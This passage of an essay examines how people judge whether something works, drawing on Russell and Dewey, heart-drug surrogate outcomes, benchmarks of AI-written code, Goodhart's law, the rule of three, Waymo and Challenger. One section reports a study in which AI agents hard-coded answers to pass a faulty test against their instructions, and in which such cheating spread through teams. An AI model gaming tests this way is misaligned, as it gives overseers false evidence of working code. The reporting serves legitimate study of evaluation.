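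This correction removes step 3 of the regress, because we only have to see whether the predicted consequences occurred, not rank them. Step 2 remains, because somebody who finds a cup in the sink still has to know that it is Russell's and that it is from this morning.

Dewey replied to Russell in *Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth* (1941), where he defined knowledge as warranted assertibility, the standing of a conclusion that inquiry has settled. *Warranted Assertibility*, a reference entry, explains more simply that an assertion is warranted by both the evidence for it and the reliability of the guidance it gives. So step 1 misdescribes Dewey too. But that doesn't settle the matter, because people can ask for the evidence behind the evidence.

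Dewey's theory offers two places to stop asking for warrant, and one is perception. For Dewey, merely perceiving something is a case of "having", which he distinguished from knowing. What a person has in this sense is neither true nor false, so it needs no warrant. James had said something similar about new experiences, that "they simply come and are". The philosopher Ernest Nagel explained Dewey's point in lectures at Columbia in 1947, which Patrick Suppes, a student in the audience, later wrote up in *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic* (1969).

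Inspection can also stop wherever nobody has a real doubt. On Nagel's account, a Deweyan inquiry begins when something is unsettled, and it needs some settled facts to work with. A person looking for a missing invoice does not first have to prove that the filing cabinet exists, though a later doubt about the cabinet would begin another inquiry.

Whether this ends the regress depends on what the last step is. Suppes reports that Nagel could not tell whether inquiry, for Dewey, ends in a having or a knowing, and that it seemed to be both in different respects. If it ends in a having, such as seeing a pattern of shapes on a screen, there is nothing yet to assert. Knowing that an invoice is in the wrong folder requires a judgement, and that judgement could have been wrong. Dewey has moved the regress to observation, and he can reasonably stop there as long as nobody has grounds to doubt the observer.

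Russell's account of verification also had to end with someone looking. In 1910 he held that all verification consists in connecting a belief with obvious propositions, such as those about what a person can plainly see, and he admitted that a proposition can seem obvious and still be false. The two men disagreed about whether to call this last step knowledge.

People can also act before they know that something works. Russell describes a walker who comes to a fork in a country road with no signpost and nobody to ask. The walker takes one road without believing it is the right one, and keeps looking for someone who knows. A patient can likewise take Tao's cancer drug without being sure it works, with only as much confidence as the trial supports. The regress is a much bigger problem for people who say they know that something works than for people deciding to try it.

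### Six blanks in "it works"

Anyone who checks whether something works soon finds it unclear what to look for, because "it works" is short for a longer claim: this output works for purpose *P*, by measure *M*, in conditions *C*, over time *T*, compared with alternative *A*, for people *B*. Speakers usually leave out most of these six details, and listeners fill them in with whatever they themselves care about.

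A hypothetical British building supplies company receives 1,000 invoices a month, which a script written by an AI reads and files. In March the script filed 980 correctly, compared with 950 for a temporary clerk the month before and an average of 970 for the bookkeeper who used to do the job. The other 20 invoices were from overseas suppliers and included no VAT (a sales tax that companies can claim back on their purchases). The script filed them with invoices that did include it, so the company wrongly claimed back £300 on each, or £6,000 that month. The same thing happened in April and May, though the bookkeeper had never made that mistake.

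The office manager says that the script works, and the company's accountant says that it doesn't.

| Blank | Office manager | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get bills to the right person for payment | Send the tax authority a correct return |
| Measure | Share of invoices in the right folder | Tax wrongly claimed back |
| Conditions | An ordinary month's post | Any month's post, with overseas purchases checked separately |
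| Time | March | The quarter, March to May |
| Alternative | The temporary clerk | The bookkeeper |
| People | Staff who pay the suppliers | Owners, who must repay the tax |
| Result | 98% correct, against 95% | £18,000 wrongly claimed, against nothing |

Both claims are true. The manager can accept all the accountant's figures and still say that the script does what she wanted, and the accountant can accept hers. They disagree almost entirely because they have different purposes and measures in mind. The script puts a larger share of invoices in the right folder than either the bookkeeper or the clerk, over one month or three, but every month it leads to more tax being wrongly claimed than the bookkeeper does. If the two of them first said which purpose and measure they meant, they could skip most of the argument and discuss whether to have a person file the overseas invoices.

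This doesn't make truth depend on who is speaking. In *Philosophical Essays*, Russell mocked James's essay *The Will to Believe* (1896) for seeming to recommend Catholicism to the French and faith in the Mahdi, an Islamic redeemer, to Arabs, although the two creeds conflict. The manager's and the accountant's claims, however, are compatible. Once the blanks are filled in, each is true or false for everybody, and anyone can check by counting the folders.

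Russell's examples are harder than they need to be, partly because he doesn't specify for whom a belief is supposed to work, over how many years and compared with what. Without those details, the question of whether belief in Rousseau's doctrine "worked" has no answer. A historian could make progress on whether it helped French peasants own land by 1800, compared with their neighbours across the Rhine. But the added details would not tell the historian how to weigh the peasants' land against the lives lost in the Terror, so Russell's point about politics still holds.

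The conditions are the blank that a tester can most easily fill in wrongly without noticing. Russell jokes that Dewey, handed a disordered pack of cards and asked what order they are in, would sort them first and then report the order. The joke misreads Dewey unfairly, but software developers do something like it when they tidy up test data. If the developer had removed the invoices with unusual tax entries before testing the script, it might have scored 100%, but that score would have applied to a kind of post that the company never receives.

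A phase 3 trial is persuasive largely because the investigators have to specify six things, most of them before they start: the disease, the outcome they will measure, the dose and setting, the length of follow-up, the comparison treatment and the patients they will admit. When Prasad's patients ask for a drug that has passed its trial in a different kind of tumour, they are asking doctors to rely on that trial's result even though one of the six, the disease, is different.

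### When the checker is also an AI

With so much output to assess, people will want software to assess it for them. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Carole Lee (2026) considers one such case, the automated tools that assess scientific research. She traces the growing interest in these tools to a shortage of peer reviewers, studies that other researchers cannot replicate, and science that AI has fabricated. She warns that scientists have often taken a marker of credibility out of its original context and used it for a purpose it doesn't suit, a mistake she calls "inference by false ascent".

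Suppose a tool predicts fairly well whether a psychology experiment will give the same result when repeated, and a university then uses the tool's scores to decide whom to promote. Nobody has checked whether the tool works for that purpose. A researcher who repeats safe experiments might outscore one who made a discovery.

Lee thinks AI tools are especially prone to this because people dispute what the tools are for and whether a tool built for one purpose will serve another, and because the technical demands of building them favour large data sets over data that fit the question. Her remedy, which she calls critically engaged pragmatism, is a norm that scientific communities should vigorously scrutinize what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. She thinks such a tool cannot be an objective arbiter of credibility, because its own credibility depends on the same kind of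 critical discussion as everything else in science.

This is Russell's regress in a practical form. If an AI checks the invoice script, "the checker works" is another claim with six blanks, and a second AI that checks the first adds six more. More checkers may well catch more errors, but at some point a person has to compare a checker's verdicts with cases whose answers somebody has established another way. Russell similarly said that to show that usefulness is a sign of truth, people would already have to know, in many cases, which things are true.

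The vigorous scrutiny that Lee's norm requires takes time from experts, who are scarce in science, but much less time than having them read everything. A panel that spends a month establishing what a tool can do for one purpose may save its colleagues from reading thousands of papers, provided they use the tool only for that purpose.

### Looking only at results

A pragmatist can accept all this and reply that none of the six blanks concerns reasons or inner workings. The accountant found the £18,000 by comparing invoices with tax returns. Neither she nor the manager opened the script, and they would not have learned more about March if they had. On this reply, Russell's regress defeats anyone who wants to examine nothing, but not someone who examines only results.

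The reply is a good one, and it fits what careful objectors actually say, since Prasad was relying on a phase 3 trial.

The objector still has to do more than glance at the results, because somebody has to ask where the figures came from. If the manager's 98% came from a log that the script wrote about itself, she doesn't yet know whether the script worked. She would have to open some folders or find out how the log gets its numbers. The second is an inspection of the evidence rather than the product. Russell worried that if warrant depended on future effects, people with enough power could arrange a society in which it was correct to deny that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That is unfair to Dewey, who required public and objective conditions, but a software company can still manipulate its results, for example by closing its complaints desk so that no complaints are recorded.

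The objector also has to choose which conditions to test, because there are far too many to test them all. Someone who read the invoice script might notice that it never uses the supplier's country, and would then know to test overseas invoices. Without reading it, the objector could pick 200 of the quarter's invoices at random and check each by hand. Since 2% of the quarter's invoices were misfiled, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one misfiled invoice. For an error that affected one invoice in 10,000, the chance would be about 2%, and reading the script might well be quicker.

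## What if the measured outcome is not the one that matters?

A random sample of invoices helps the building supplies company only if the person checking them knows what to look for. Someone who counted only misfiled invoices would miss the £18,000 of wrongly claimed tax, however large the sample.

An *outcome measure* is the quantity people record when they say something works, such as the share of invoices in the right folder. The measure may differ from what they want because it tracks something else, because a serious harm happens where nobody is recording, or because somebody learns to raise the number without doing the job. In some fields people cannot agree on what to record.

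### Heart drugs that worked on the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that stopped the extra beats. In a 1983 study described in *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy*, a single dose of flecainide suppressed all the extra beats in all 35 patients for between an hour and a day.

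The study recorded patients' extra heartbeats as a *surrogate* for survival, which was what the patients wanted. A surrogate is a measure that people use in place of the result they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to record. It sounded reasonable that if extra beats come before sudden deaths, stopping the beats should prevent some of the deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. Doctors first gave each patient one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and monitored whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it did entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits, or 75%,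 entered this comparison. Judged by suppression of extra beats, the drug had therefore already worked for everyone in it.

In 1989 the CAST investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths and their causes after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
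|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat. The investigators continued with moricizine in a revised trial, described in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), and stopped that one early too.

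A surrogate is a safe substitute for the real outcome if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Write *D* for death, *B* for the extra beats and *Z* for the treatment. The condition is

$$P(D \mid B, Z) = P(D \mid B)$$

A doctor who knows how many extra heartbeats a patient has should learn nothing more about the risk of death from knowing which pill the patient takes. If that had been true, and fewer extra beats meant less risk, the patients on the drugs would have died less often. They died more than twice as often, so the drugs must have had some other effect on the heart that outweighed any benefit from a steadier rhythm. The investigators still did not know what that effect was when they published their final figures.

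People can overgeneralize a bad result as easily as a good one. Everyone in the trial had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current use, criticizes doctors for going on to avoid flecainide in other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence that it was harmful there.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers usually check a program with functional tests, in which they run it on chosen inputs and check whether it does the right thing. These tests don't ordinarily include attempts to break in, so a program can pass all of them and still have a serious security hole that nobody has recorded.

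In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when AI agents write code with little human review. They collected 186 features from open-source projects in which a human programmer's original code had a security hole that was later repaired. They asked agents to write each feature afresh, then tested the code separately for function and security. The agent that did best on function, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so about four out of five of its working solutions had a security hole.

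One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular system for building websites. The secure version does a dummy calculation even when an account has no usable password, so every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped the calculation and replied at once. It still gave the correct answer to every login, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

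Newer agents write working code far more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, and they produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best of the six on security, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the figures do not show how much agents improved. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) allows a better comparison because it tested current models on the tasks that Zhao and colleagues had used. These models wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks, compared with 45% for the Claude 4 Sonnet agent. Kadam did find that security improves as models become more capable.

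Some of these failures happened despite careful work. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java component that imports user-uploaded files. It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines of code, tested them with 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt files. The component then passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the standard reader for that file format, which will create any kind of program object that an uploaded file specifies, including one chosen by an attacker. Two other agents used the safe version of the same reader. More checks of the kind Kimi-K3 wrote would probably have passed too.

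Both benchmarks consist of tasks that people are known to have got wrong, so they don't measure what share of ordinary AI-written code is insecure. Evidence from real projects is more favourable to the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors. Taken together, the agents' code had fewer "security smells" (patterns that often indicate a weakness) than the humans' code.

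Functional tests leave out more than security. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests. The reviewers did not know whether an AI or a person had written the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. That figure allows for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejections were about style, but in others the code did not fix the problem or broke something else.

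The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR points out that human developers don't work this way. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Kadam found that more capable models also write more maintainable code, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

A maintainer's approval is also just a measure, and not an especially good one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 maintainer-approved changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Of the 28 that came with tests, 17 had tests that the original code could also pass, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup.

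### Aiming at the measure

Nobody designed flecainide to give misleading results on a heart monitor, but measures become even less reliable when people, or AI systems, have a reason to raise them. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted by Loi, 2026, in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*).

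Part of the effect needs no dishonesty. Suppose a program's test score *M* is the sum of its real quality *V* and an extra amount *E*, which covers everything that raises the score without making the program better. Somebody generates many programs and keeps the one with the highest score. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average program that comes from real quality is, on average,

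$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If quality and luck vary equally, half the lead reflects quality. The problem gets worse when the developer tries to raise *M*, because most of the effort will go into *E* if *E* is easier to increase than *V*.

Kadam's review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code found this problem with automatic quality checkers. Some models trained to satisfy a checker learned to write trivial programs. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to problems a checker reported, the number of reported problems fell, but a separate AI judge rated the code lower for every model.

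In AI research, *reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how it spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could get a perfect score only by breaking these rules, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer whenever the faulty test's input appeared.

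Agents working alone broke the rules 7% of the time. In teams, 33% broke them in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Telling an agent that only the results count can apparently be enough to make it fake them. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was equally empty but the sentence was left out.

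Cheating then spread through the shared record of the team's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then looked at the record cheated anyway, having seen there a method that would get past the test. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% compared with 32%), though most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

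These rates come from an artificial situation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

People can game a clinical trial in similar ways, as Prasad explains in his second post on Tao's cancer drug. One method uses progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Doctors detect growth with scans, so a drug can appear to help if it makes the sicker patients stop coming for them.

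Suppose a hypothetical trial has two groups of 100 patients, one of which takes a useless, toxic drug. In each group, 50 patients' tumours will grow within six months. On the drug, 20 of those 50 feel too ill to attend any scans, and the analysts leave them out, assuming they would have done as well as everybody else. The analysts then see growth in 30 of the remaining 80 patients, or 37.5%, compared with 50% in the other group, so the drug seems to have cut the risk by a quarter. Prasad says he can't prove that this has ever happened, but that several drugs have all the properties it would take.

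Counting deaths instead of scans would prevent that trick, because a death is much harder to miss, but it wouldn't fix a weak comparison. Suppose 60% of patients survive for two years on the new drug, 60% on the best existing treatment and 50% on an outdated one. A company that compares its drug with the outdated treatment will find a real gain of ten percentage points, even though patients would survive just as often on the best existing treatment. Giving the comparison group poor care after the trial treatment ends has much the same effect. Prasad thinks both have probably happened.

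He concludes that nobody needs an AI to make a useless drug look good, since companies already know how to do it cheaply. That is plausible, but it weakens his original argument, which treated a positive phase 3 trial as settling whether a drug works. By his own account, we can't tell how much to trust the result without finding out who dropped out of the trial and what the comparison group received.

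### When nobody agrees what to count

In medicine and software, people can usually recognise a harm once somebody points it out, but in ethics they may not agree that it is a harm. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write its policy on who should get the last intensive-care bed. Some people would give the bed to the youngest patient, and others would draw lots. The hospital could try both policies and count the survivors under each, but people also disagree about whether to choose a policy by the number of survivors.

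Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, argues that judging outputs alone fails in ethics research. The opposing view is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on how it was produced, so readers should assess the argument regardless of whether an AI wrote it. Loi replies that this assumes ethics has truths for an argument to get right. *Expressivists* think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, so they care how a person formed and tested the attitude. In another tradition, from Socrates to Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, philosophy is partly self-examination, and an argument that no person is committed to loses much of its purpose. Philosophers have not settled which of these views is right, so Loi wants authors to publish a record of how they worked with AI, which would let all readers judge the work by their own standards.

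Loi's paper is an example of what it recommends. AI models drafted passages under Loi's direction, and a public archive records the revisions. One reader might look there for places where Loi corrected the models' reasoning, another for evidence that the questions were really Loi's, and a third mostly for signs that the method was inventive. Loi thinks this variety protects against gaming, since no faked record could satisfy all these readers at once, but adds that the protection would fail if one idea of authorship became dominant. This seems optimistic even with that condition, because an AI that can fake one kind of evidence can probably fake all three in the same archive.

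The argument also doesn't show that the record would help the hospital. Someone who believes ethics has right answers can admit that others disagree, read the case for drawing lots, and ignore how the author came to write it. Loi accepts that reading the output may be enough for simple arguments with clear premises.

But reading an ethical argument is a form of inspection, because the output consists of reasons. So Loi's opponents, who want readers to check the argument carefully, do not support the pragmatist objector. The hospital cannot find out whether its policy works until people agree, at least roughly, on what the policy is for. Dewey would have told them to try a policy and revise their aims based on what happened, but they would still have to give each other reasons for the revisions.

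### Is the cure a better measure?

Outside ethics, the pragmatist can reply, with good reason, that people who find a measure misleading should get a better one and do not need to look inside the product. The heart trial strongly supports this, because a plausible mechanism had misled doctors. Flecainide slows the electrical signals that produce extra beats, so a doctor who had studied it more closely in 1985 might have prescribed it with more confidence. Counting deaths revealed the mistake even though nobody could explain them.

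Better measures and clearer requests help with software too. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both secure and functional rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and it wrote almost as much working code as before. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) likewise found that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved programs that agents wrote from scratch. But most solutions in Wu and colleagues' experiment still failed to be both, and the added sentence hardly helped with some weaknesses, such as revealing data that a user should not see. To avoid that weakness, an agent has to work out who should see which data, which the task description did not specify.

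The reply doesn't explain how anyone can discover that a measure is bad before it does damage. In the heart trial, researchers discovered it when 37 more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, in groups of nearly the same size. That was far better than letting doctors go on prescribing the drugs, but someone first had to see a reason to run the trial. The trial's official description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, gives that reason. Beta blockers, which steady the heartbeat, had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, but researchers could not tell whether the steadier heartbeat or some other effect of the drugs was responsible. They had found this gap in the argument for the surrogate by examining the reasons behind it.

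An objector might prefer to record more outcomes from the start, so that warning signs show up in the data. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial where the investigators recorded a warning sign but discounted it. They gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a drug called lorcainide and 47 a placebo. After six weeks, nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo. Among the patients whose hearts the investigators could still monitor, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregular rhythms, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular rhythms and said that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. The deaths may even explain part of the drug's good result on rhythm, since the investigators could not record irregular rhythms in patients who had already died.

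Recording more outcomes also produces more false alarms. The lorcainide investigators made 48 comparisons besides survival. If a drug does nothing, and each of 48 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 91%. Somebody has to decide which differences to take seriously. That is much harder for a slight change in a blood test than for nine deaths against one, and with the blood test a doctor would want to know how the drug could have caused the change.

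People can also test the measure itself. Wu and colleagues took many of their tasks from an earlier collection. Their five security experts found that many of its tests searched a program's text for certain words without checking what the program did. An insecure program could pass if those words appeared in its comments, which have no effect when a program runs. The experts rewrote the tests and tried them on programs with known faults, keeping a security test only if the insecure version failed it and the repaired version passed. They then copied lines of the repair into the insecure program as comments and checked that it still failed.

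That procedure harms nobody, and people could use it for far more than code. But it requires known faults. Somebody had already found every security hole in the benchmark, often in a program that had been working well until then.

Examining the measure takes expertise, but usually much less than examining every output, since one test may judge thousands of programs. AI may reduce the work further. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, reports that flaws in the tests are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. Some of the tests it examined were strict enough to reject good solutions, the opposite of the fault that Wu and colleagues found.

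This is best done before anyone has announced a success. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its teammates that a test was faulty and reminded them of the rule. Of the agents who received the warning, 20% cheated when the record did not yet show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when it showed that it had.

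## How long must something work before its success counts?

Counting deaths was the right way to judge the heart drugs, but the investigators followed their patients for an average of ten months before publishing the totals. They would probably have learned nothing from a week of counting.

Early success can be misleading because some failures are rare and others are delayed. If a thousand people take a new pill for one day, doctors will almost certainly see an allergic reaction that affects one person in a hundred. They will not see a cancer that takes ten years to grow, even if a million people take the pill for one day.

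### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* uses and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

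Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* uses without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, *n* uses in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

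If 500 patients take Tao's cancer drug in its trial and none has a fatal reaction, the rule puts the upper limit on the rate of fatal reactions at 0.6%. That risk hardly matters to somebody who will otherwise die of cancer, but if ten million healthy people took the drug as a preventive pill, a rate of 0.6% would kill 60,000 of them. Prasad mentioned patients who accept a drug on the evidence of five people. The approximation is inaccurate for such small numbers, but the exact equation shows that five patients without a bad reaction cannot rule out a rate of 45%.

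Showing that something is very reliable takes a very long record of success. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure. A computer may be able to test a program on three million inputs overnight, but a drug or a car can't be tested that quickly.

### What 271 million miles can show

In the early 2010s, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing three by the human death rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this figure from Kalra and Paddock. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years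 to cover that distance.

No developer had come close. Fortune (2016) reported that the longest record at the time was about 1.3 million miles, and Paddock said that even 10 million would not support a statistical conclusion. By the rule of three, 1.3 million miles without a death could not rule out a death rate 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before people started using them.

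A perfect record is also a test that a good car would probably fail. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still be expected to have one or two deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 22% chance of having none. After each death, the car has to travel further to show the same thing. An extension of the same calculation gives these distances:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a death rate no higher than the human one |
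|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Showing that the cars are better than people, rather than no worse, takes even longer. RAND, the research institute where Paddock worked, estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and the car technology company Mobileye estimated that it would take 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which lists these estimates, criticizes them for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

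Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has nearly reached their figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, by the injury lawyer Reyes (2026), lists three fatal crashes involving its cars up to August 2026. In January 2025, several vehicles collided in San Francisco. That September, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit the rider. In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

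Only the first two crashes happened before July 2026. If both count against Waymo, the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human death rate. If neither counts, the limit is 1.11, still slightly above the human rate. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers the whole country and every kind of road, but Waymo also says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not publish one.

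Injuries are much more common, so they allow a firmer conclusion. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the same rate as human drivers in the same areas, they would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured somebody. They had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to luck.

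An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After excluding the minor scrapes that human drivers don't usually report, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, but it had driven very little there.

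These results apply to the kind of driving Waymo does. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get almost no snow. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who were drunk or half asleep. In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. It is still open for deaths and for freeways, but the evidence on injuries on city streets is now strong.

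The rule of three also assumes that the product stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), says that inferring safety from accident-free driving requires that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Waymo has changed its software many times during those 271 million miles and pools the results, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each version. So the company assesses each version before release, including the vehicle's design and behavior, instead of relying on the old software's record to decide whether the new software is safe. It then uses the crash record to check how good those assessments were.

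The miles are also not fully independent of each other, since every car runs much the same software. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, had driven more than 118 million miles without drivers by February 2026. In April its cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault like this can go millions of miles without appearing and then affect hundreds of cars in one afternoon.

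That account of Wuhan comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which also shows what people can learn by reading the reports behind a good record. The article reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The overall injury rate doesn't show that stopping is the weak point, or that it would matter much more on a freeway than on a side street.

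### The shuttle's 24 good flights

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The shuttles had flown 24 times before and returned every time. By the exact version of the rule, 24 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 12%.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA had judged the risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Supporting that figure from the shuttle's record alone would have required about 300,000 flights without a loss. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles,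 or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Challenger broke up because a rubber ring failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. After earlier flights, engineers had recovered the boosters and found that gas had eaten into some of the rings. Because those flights had succeeded, officials came to accept the damage. One ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that nobody had designed the rings to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little assurance about the next.

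The rings are a counterexample to the objector's claim that an inspection adds nothing for somebody who knows the record. Someone who knew about all 24 successful flights and had also seen the damaged rings would have had good reason to expect worse from the next launch than someone who knew only about the flights. Even if the objector counts the damage as one more result, the engineers found it only by taking apart and inspecting boosters that had just worked.

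Feynman took track records seriously. He cited nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, and thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 might be fair for a mature design. With special care over parts and inspection, he wrote, engineers might get below 1 in 100. A manager could have seen from that longer record of similar rockets, without opening a booster, that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 was absurd.

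### Delayed failures

The rule of three can't detect a delayed failure. If every unit of a product breaks after six weeks, a thousand units that have run for five weeks will have a perfect record, and the rule will give a failure rate below 0.3%.

Delay matters more as production gets faster. If a team puts *r* outputs into use each week and takes *L* weeks to learn that one has failed, then by the time it hears about the first failure it will have released

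$$r \times L$$

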